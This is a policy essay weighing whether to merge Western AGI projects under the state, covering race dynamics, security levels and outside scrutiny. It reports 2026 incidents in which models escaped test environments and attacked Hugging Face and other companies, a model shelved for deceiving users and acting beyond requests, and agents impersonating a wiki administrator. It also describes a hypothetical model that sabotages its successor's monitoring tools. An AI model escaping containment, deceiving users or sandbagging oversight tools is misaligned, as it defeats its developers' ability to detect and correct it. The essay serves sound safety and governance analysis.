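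With these numbers, a state needs only a little trust in the other state for holding back to be the better choice. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

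The result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth 12, the state would race even if it fully trusted its rival. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous leaders think victory would be. An American president who expected to control superintelligence safely might not see a trust dilemma.

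Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government races despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it races, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. An agreement with inspections could reverse the decision by lowering the risk from China to below 10 per cent.

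A state that lets inspectors in usually risks revealing other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, which other countries could already see, and it would not yet be part of the wider economy. A merger might make inspection easier by leaving one organisation to check instead of several, but only if the project accepted inspection, which a secret project built to win a race probably would not.

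Their argument matters most for people who think superintelligence will decide who dominates the world. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as Tabarrok does, has less reason to fear an attack on a leading project, but also less reason to want a Manhattan Project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

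### Companies that slowed down without merging

Events in 2026 show that companies can sometimes stop even while they have close rivals, so a merger may not be the only way to make them careful.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It had recently discovered that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company.

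OpenAI had been slower to act on earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The longer pause came only after Hugging Face had been attacked, made the attack public and reported it to the police. A company can evidently stop for an alarming public incident, but we learn less from this about whether it would stop for ambiguous evidence that nobody outside the company had seen.

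OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that point. The company planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because of problems it found in its own tests. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. The test results reached people who could act on them, and OpenAI cancelled the launch while it still had strong competitors.

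Commercial circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that deceives its users is also a poor product. And a company gives up less by cancelling a release than by stopping research, since it can keep using or studying the model internally. By mid-November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

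OpenAI also has a safety committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know which models were delayed or why. It also raises concerns that the members are part-time and seem to have no dedicated staff. The requests show that people with formal authority can slow a competing company down, but not how often the committee should have asked for a delay.

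Companies would find it easier to slow down together than alone. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), senior employees from several leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

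Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding on its own to do so for safety.

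If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets a company slow down alone but forbids companies from agreeing to slow down together, which would hurt each of them less. A Lawfare article argued that a coordinated pause might be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Supporters of a government-led merger have a fair point here, because a single project can pause without an agreement with competitors. But the government could solve the same problem with a much smaller step. Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one to begin.

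Both companies have also asked for binding rules. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Such rules would apply to every leading company, so none would fall behind its American rivals by obeying. But companies have an interest in rules they can accept, and the details could turn out weak. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation in September, so a common rule may be no easier to get than a merger.

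### Forethought's verdict

Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether merging Western AGI projects would be good or bad. Its best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because one project would hold too much power. It expects merging to help little with racing, because competition with China would probably get worse and good regulation could control much of the competition between American companies without a merger.

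OpenAI's delays in 2026 support part of this reasoning, since they show that competing companies can be more careful than a simple model of a race would predict. But the case against merging also relies on regulation that the United States does not yet have, and the antitrust suit makes it riskier for companies to create a substitute themselves. Forethought accepts that it could be wrong if rules failed to reduce domestic racing, or if China could not speed up much in response.

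Forethought's verdict also reflects its authors' belief that the chance of a disaster from misalignment is below 10 per cent. They say this is lower than many people's estimates, so they give more weight to the danger of concentrated power. Someone who feared misalignment more might accept that danger for a few extra months of safety work, if they were confident the project would use the time that way. Forethought thinks the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than whether there is one project or several.

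## Whether state control improves security, and what security does for safety

A merged American project would gain no time for safety checks if China could copy its model overnight. Supporters of a state project often argue that only a government could prevent this, since governments already guard nuclear weapons and military secrets.

An AI developer has to protect its model weights, methods, data centres and staff. The weights are the most valuable, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The methods make training cheaper or models more capable. An enemy that can't steal anything might still wreck the data centres, which hold the chips. A foreign government can also bribe or threaten staff, who know the methods.

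Weights and methods leak in different ways. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and may leave traces. But a person can explain some methods in a ten-minute conversation, which no firewall can block.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually keep out.

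| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight limits on who can use the weights, software that makes copying them harder |
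| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. One difficulty is that a company can't easily isolate a model that it sells online to millions of customers. RAND wanted special hardware developed for this.

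The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

SL5 is still a goal more than two years after RAND's judgement. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 requirements, aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, because these take years to prepare. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to get there. Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate how far each has got, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI.

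Methods may be harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, makes compartmentalization its central principle, meaning that people learn only what their own work requires. Stopping the most capable states could take isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might require government support.

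### The Gladstone investigation

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris investigated what it would take to secure a national project. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data-centre executives and researchers at leading AI companies. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces and intelligence staff, who looked for ways to attack it.

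One visitor estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the $2 billion facility. The facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris left out the details of the attack but reported that cheap additions to the building would block its simplest versions.

Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Many essential components come from China, including parts of the transformers that supply data centres with power. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running even when it is off. A spy who tampered with them could gain access to many AI data centres at once.

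A former OpenAI researcher described two software flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's best model and copy them undetected. He said staff had reported both flaws and management left them open for months. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory, possibly OpenAI, estimated that well over half of the researchers at such labs were born abroad, many of them in China. Former intelligence officials said Beijing pressures such people through relatives still living in China.

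Nearly all these sources are anonymous, and long passages of the published report are blacked out, so readers can't check its most alarming claim, that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Many interviewees had also spent their careers looking for threats. But the claim that the laboratories could not resist a determined state fits what RAND found a year earlier.

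Harris and Harris want a national project to build new data centres in remote places, because the teams they consulted doubted that anyone could bring an existing one up to standard. They want vetting that is faster and more thorough than the government's. They also insist that the project sabotage Chinese AI development from the start. Sabotage might lengthen the American lead, but it could also provoke the attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear. Harris and Harris accept that risk because they think China will probably attack a leading American company anyway.

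Harris and Harris don't recommend that the government run the project. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought it would do the job badly. They would limit the government's role to supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also want the government to pay for these, since private investors have little reason to.

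### Whether the government has to take over

State control would bring some knowledge and powers that companies lack. For example, spies can sometimes work out what a computer is doing from the radio signals it gives off, and the best defences against this are classified. A government can also search its own records when it vets an employee, and can run operations against foreign spies, which companies can't legally do.

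State control could also overcome companies' reluctance to slow down for security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders knew China had probably infiltrated the company. He guessed that they feared losing the race more than being punished for poor security. A government official in charge of the company could order it to accept the delay that better security would cause.

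But most of this help doesn't require a takeover. Harris and Harris themselves want the National Security Agency (NSA) to help all the leading laboratories with security and regularly warn them about threats, whether or not a national project goes ahead. Forethought adds that the government could set very high standards and leave companies to pay to meet them, which they might do because AGI would be so profitable. New technology could also make strong security cheaper for everyone.

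Whether to merge the projects is a separate question from who commands them. Forethought accepts that merging would remove some of the places where an attacker might get in. Suppose three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 49 per cent. A single project with equally good security would have a 20 per cent chance.

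However, a single project would be a more valuable target. If China tried much harder to steal from it, the risk could rise back towards 49 per cent. The attacks might also come earlier, before the new defences were ready.

Merging does less to reduce the risk of employees passing on secrets. If each of the three companies employs 1,000 people, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on secrets in a year, the chance that somebody does so is about 26 per cent. That chance stays the same if all 3,000 people work for one project, but rises to 33 per cent if the project grows to 4,000. A spy in the merged project might also learn the methods of all three companies. Forethought points out that a big enough project could have more people and buildings to guard than the separate companies had between them.

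Forethought expects merging to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have more reason to try. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals would be a real benefit. But how much care developers take over safety depends more on the lead over China, and merging might not protect that lead any better.

### Breaches at companies and government agencies

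In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded it a few months earlier. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws in Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

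Anthropic said that Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that Anthropic noticed some of the activity and cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. An Anthropic spokesperson said in a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) that, before gaining access, Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

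The intrusion suggests that Anthropic guarded its weights better than its methods. Salary records would be of little use to a rival developer, but messages between researchers might contain an idea that takes only ten minutes to explain.

A supplier was also the suspected weak point in April, when Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used Mythos, its restricted hacking model, through a contractor's systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no sign that its own systems were affected. The users belonged to a private online group and had reportedly guessed where to find the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). They could use Mythos but had not copied its weights. A state project would also have suppliers and would need to hold them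 to the same security standard as its own staff.

RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and WikiLeaks published a collection from the CIA. Other hackers then used one of the NSA tools in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Like model weights, these tools were dangerous files that the agencies meant to keep for themselves.

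Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a national project. In December 2020 the department found that hackers had entered its networks through SolarWinds, a commercial product for managing computer systems. It said they had reached only its business networks, and Anthropic made a similar claim six years later. In 2015 the government's personnel office revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people.

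None of this proves that agencies are worse at security than AI companies. Agencies attract more skilled attackers, and the public never hears about many breaches of either. But putting a project under an agency's command would not by itself keep China out, and even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies.

### What security does for safety checks

Preventing theft helps safety mainly by preserving a project's lead, but security measures also slow research. Suppose a project is six months ahead of China and has a 50 per cent chance of losing that lead to theft. It then has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a four-month investigation of a warning sign without falling behind. Stronger security might reduce the chance of theft to 10 per cent but use up two months of the lead. The remaining four months would be just long enough for the investigation, so the project's chance of finishing in time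 would rise to 90 per cent. If the security used up three months instead, the project would fall behind before finishing the investigation, even if nothing were stolen.

A slower pace doesn't in itself improve safety, because researchers who spend an extra hour a day getting through checkpoints and moving files between isolated networks can't use that hour to test the model. Harris and Harris suggest that the government help pay for tools that make secure work more convenient.

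Security can also make it harder for a model to escape. If hardware limits the data leaving a data centre to one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, whether a Chinese hacker or the model itself is doing the copying. RAND's experts argued about how well such limits would work and how much they would interfere with ordinary use.

Events in July 2026 showed why containment matters. After OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own tests. It found three occasions when models that were supposed to attack practice software had reached the internet and broken into real companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed before that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic did the review with Irregular, a security firm, and two of the companies confirmed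 they had not detected the activity (Fortune, 2026).

Better security could have stopped the models from reaching the internet, or at least alerted someone when they did. The alert would also help with the first step of safety diligence, because an attempt to leave the test environment may be a warning sign. Someone would still have to investigate, since the model may just be following badly written instructions. The records of Anthropic's tests already existed, but nobody had examined them closely enough.

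Harris and Harris point out that a spy who could alter a model's training data might plant a hidden instruction in it, so that the finished model secretly served a foreign government. Protecting the training data would prevent this, but not unwanted aims that arise from the developer's own training. A misaligned model that helps run the security system could also weaken it from inside, as Agent-4 does in the three-company scenario.

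Strict vetting could leave a project with fewer people able to recognise a warning sign. It would exclude some foreign researchers, and others might refuse to move to a remote site and live under surveillance. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to come anyway, because they see their work as a calling. They also propose expanding an existing programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners with limited access to secrets. But few people specialise in alignment, so losing even a handful could matter a lot.

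Compartmentalization could hide a warning sign from vetted staff. The invented model, for example, writes excellent code except when it works on the tools that will monitor its successor. The team building those tools would see many errors in the code but might assume that the model was bad at programming. Other teams would see nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare the teams' results to notice the pattern, and strict need-to-know rules might prevent that.

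The project could give one safety team access to every compartment. That team would then become the most attractive target for spies, so security staff would want to keep it small and watch it closely. The project would have to decide how much extra risk of theft to accept so that someone could see all of its work. A security chief whose job depends on preventing leaks would probably allow the team too little access.

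### Which effects depend on the state

Companies can pay for many useful security measures themselves, such as letting fewer people handle the model weights, limiting how fast data leaves their systems, monitoring models during tests and holding suppliers to higher standards. These measures would make theft and escape harder whoever owns the models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted the delays that such work can cause.

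Companies probably need the government's help to protect themselves against the most capable states, because they lack its intelligence capabilities and legal powers. The government could provide this help without running the companies. The NSA could test a private company's defences, and Harris and Harris think an executive order could let companies hire and dismiss people based on the results of stricter vetting.

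State command adds the power to impose security measures on a developer whose leaders would rather go faster. A law that applied to every leading company could do much the same. The case for command is stronger if Congress won't pass such a law, or if a threat appears too suddenly for Congress to write one.

The harm to safety checks comes mostly from the level of security, whoever is in charge. A private company that tried to reach SL5 would also have to work more slowly, turn away some researchers and divide its teams. A state project would probably aim for SL5 sooner and so face these problems sooner. It would also have less freedom to relax the rules for a useful researcher who failed the vetting.

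Neither government control nor security spending ensures that a project will use the time it has protected for safety work. Many of the insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving them, especially under pressure to release something new. They expected a quick fix that hid the problem. A company could choose such a fix even if its security were perfect.

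## What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

Outsiders can make it harder for a project's leaders to use a quick fix to hide a problem, either by finding the problem themselves or by saying publicly that the fix isn't good enough. Those who now examine American AI companies include independent evaluators, academics, journalists, rival companies, regulators and Congress. A state project could keep most of them out by citing national security.

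### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. He began by predicting that the first AGI would stay secret for some months. He guessed that leading developers were already taking three to nine months to announce a new capability, and he expected them to wait longer as the stakes rose, because publicity could bring a public backlash, spur on competitors or get the project shut down. He also expected secrecy to become easier, since AI would do more of the research and fewer people would need to know about it.

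With so few people informed, only a few dozen would be responsible for judging whether the newest models could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The president would lack the expertise to judge for himself and would hesitate to consult outside experts because they might leak information.

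Kokotajlo describes the decision-makers as a "tiny group of biased people". They would have approved the training methods themselves, and would prefer to believe they had not been taking huge risks. He gives the example of a proposal to retrain a model so that staff could monitor its high-level thoughts. The arguments against it are that retraining would take time and money, make the model less powerful and might not work, and that the model is probably not thinking anything terrible anyway. A group with a shared deadline could easily talk itself out of the retraining if nobody else was there to disagree.

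He thinks such a group would be especially likely to miss a model that tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing its faults. Most faults don't make a model do this, so developers can find and correct them. But he expects a hurried project to produce at least a few models that hide their faults, and a single one could be catastrophic if it were more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems. He concludes that secret development would most likely end with a misaligned AGI that its leaders believed was aligned.

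The "unethical" in his title refers mainly to the power a few people would hold. Even if the AGI were aligned, the few who controlled it could use it to take over the government or, less drastically, might ask it how to avoid standing trial for their earlier recklessness. Everyone else would be affected by decisions they had never heard about.

Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish their model weights. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them and criticise the safety case. His suggestions include:

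- public scores for a developer's best internal models, once those models reach a set level of ability
- monitored access to every model in internal use for at least ten thousand outside researchers
- a published safety case, open to public comment
- freedom for employees to criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. How much this helps depends on how hard the problem is to spot. Suppose each expert has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, independently of the others. Thirty experts would then find it about 96 per cent of the time, so ten thousand could hardly do better. If each expert had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, thirty would find it about 3 per cent of the time and ten thousand almost always would. Real experts often miss the same things because they share the same training, which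 is another reason to include people from elsewhere.

But ten thousand researchers who could only send a model questions might still miss what a few insiders could find. In *AI 2027*, the best evidence against Agent-4 comes from disturbing its internal workings and scanning its internal activity, which ordinary users can't do. Kokotajlo's plan would therefore need to give some outsiders deeper access than others. He also accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, so his measures would help people find and judge warning signs but put only indirect pressure on leaders to act.

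### Whether openness helps rivals

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because each announcement would make rivals race harder, and a developer that cut corners might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying, whether or not the American public knows. He notes that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

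One reader replied that this argument deals with China but not with other American companies, which are probably worse at spying than the Soviet Union was. Published scores would show those companies which lines of research work and help them attract investment. Access to the model would help them train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The reader thought the disagreement might come down to how much time competitors would gain. The reader also worried about misuse, and noted that companies don't currently let academics use versions of their models without safeguards.

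Another reader thought monitoring could prevent most misuse among only ten thousand people. This reader also asked whether companies would really spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, helping the rivals catch up would do little harm, and openness could bring in people outside the industry. The reader argued that investors and AI staff mostly know what is going on already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first reader was sympathetic but pointed out that openness might still pass a careful company's methods to a reckless one.

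A merger would largely remove the objection about American companies, because few or none would be left to benefit. The objection about China would remain, and Kokotajlo's answer to it weakens as security improves, because if a state project could keep out Chinese spies, its published test scores would give Beijing new information. He has a better reply when it comes to the safety case itself, since an explanation of why a model is safe contains little that would help a rival build one faster. A project could therefore publish much of it even if its security were excellent.

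### Rivals as watchdogs

A rival company's staff are among the few outsiders who can both recognise a flaw in a leading model and gain from exposing it. They can buy access to the model, run the same tests on it as on their own models, and hire people who have left its developer.

Forethought thinks reduced outside scrutiny matters most for secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty serves particular people, such as the head of the project or a president, while appearing to work for everyone. A single project could probably install a secret loyalty with less risk of discovery, since fewer independent experts could expose it. If the project worked closely with the government, the officials best placed to investigate might be the people the model secretly served.

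Rival developers can miss problems, though. They can test only the models that a company sells, and a secret loyalty might have no effect until the model encountered a particular phrase or situation. A company may also keep quiet about a fault that its own models share. Hugging Face itself, rather than a competing laboratory, exposed the attack against it. But OpenAI's account of the attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar break-ins in its own records. A single merged project would leave no second developer to learn from such a disclosure.

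A single project could open itself to outside scrutiny. Forethought suggests, for example, that it could publish its risk analyses and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, which would give thousands of users access to the models. But the project could reverse this policy. A company that closes itself off may lose customers to a competitor, but a monopoly with government funding would have much less to lose.

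### What METR found at Anthropic

Much of the best evidence about what outsiders can achieve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot study of the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In March 2026, Anthropic also showed METR the full text of a report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further.

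In August, Anthropic published a much broader assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). On misalignment, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment would do little harm. It then argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring would probably catch many of the remaining problems. It acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

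METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no wider access to the company's staff or systems, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or deleted parts of it, but did neither.

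Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It is worrying that their verdict rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, since those are improving quickly.

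The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards, and no way of knowing it. METR could at least tell the public that the omitted examples made the monitoring look weaker.

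By then METR had far more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that Anthropic gave them company computers and office space and has no veto over their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, wrote that the arrangement raised questions about independence.

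The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the central estimate in the private report was only just below two, though Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. In the private report, Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

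METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but most of the evidence it found most informative stayed secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed this material because it might help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the deletions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

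*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

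METR's reviews since then partly answer the criticism that it would be too friendly. While working inside Anthropic, it told the public that the company's safety argument was inadequate and that a warning threshold may have been crossed. The criticism about authority still applies, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after the next unwelcome report. Evaluators inside a state project would be in much the same position unless a law protected them.

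### Companies keep secrets too

Private ownership doesn't guarantee openness. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. Some of them impersonated the site's administrator. The public learned about this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*).

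OpenAI was also slow to fully disclose the Hugging Face attack. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that METR's August investigation showed that events were much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have no wish to play the incident down, but the investigation did add to what OpenAI had told the public.

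Anthropic wrote to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into strangers' systems, attributing them to a badly configured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted responsibility and agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic has also been frank about some of its mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

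A government could force companies to disclose such things, and a company that had to open its records to inspectors could not wait months to mention the wiki. State control might therefore let more people outside the development team see warning signs. Those people would mostly be officials, though, and the public might see less than before.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this evidence should be public because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator who announces only a verdict is therefore asking for trust. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists reach their own conclusions and tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one. It is also the main way companies learn about each other's safety methods, because private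 exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry also gain much less than company employees do from going fast, though a disaster would harm them as much as anyone.

### The move to classify testing

Trump's executive order of June 2026 was a step towards secret testing in the United States. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency the job of measuring models' hacking ability, and the measurements are classified. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to the text published by the White House, officials will share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

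Breaking Defense (2026) points out that sharing unreleased models is voluntary, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's measurements. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme. The order therefore moved an important decision from a civilian department to an intelligence agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release.

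The order does not explain why the tests have to be secret. Its stated aims are to defend public and private computer systems and to stop foreign adversaries from stealing American technology. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had both drawn attention to the risk to critical infrastructure. There are sensible reasons to keep such tests secret. Detailed results could show criminals which attacks a model is good at, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model for the score it wanted.

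Those reasons apply less to misalignment. A published account of how a model deceived its testers gives a hacker little help, and other researchers need the details to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. So far the order covers only hacking, and METR has continued to publish its work on misalignment. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a third law firm, warns that classification lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. The government may already have done so in its framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October.

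Dean Ball, a former senior White House policy adviser who now works for OpenAI, objected that the testing would be "primarily classified" and that intelligence agencies would run it. He was speaking on a podcast covered in Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to ‘Very Scary Outcomes’*. He fears that this could end with the government controlling who may use the best models, and he thought a government monopoly would threaten civil liberties whichever party was in power. He also complained that roughly 15 people (the number is his own impression) were improvising the policy without a deep knowledge of AI.

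Ball's employer would lose money if the government restricted access to its models, so he is not a neutral critic. But he argued for more openness before he joined the company, and wrote a set of transparency proposals with Kokotajlo. His complaint about the 15 people also resembles Kokotajlo's fear of a small group deciding for everyone, though Ball worries about access and Kokotajlo about undetected misalignment.

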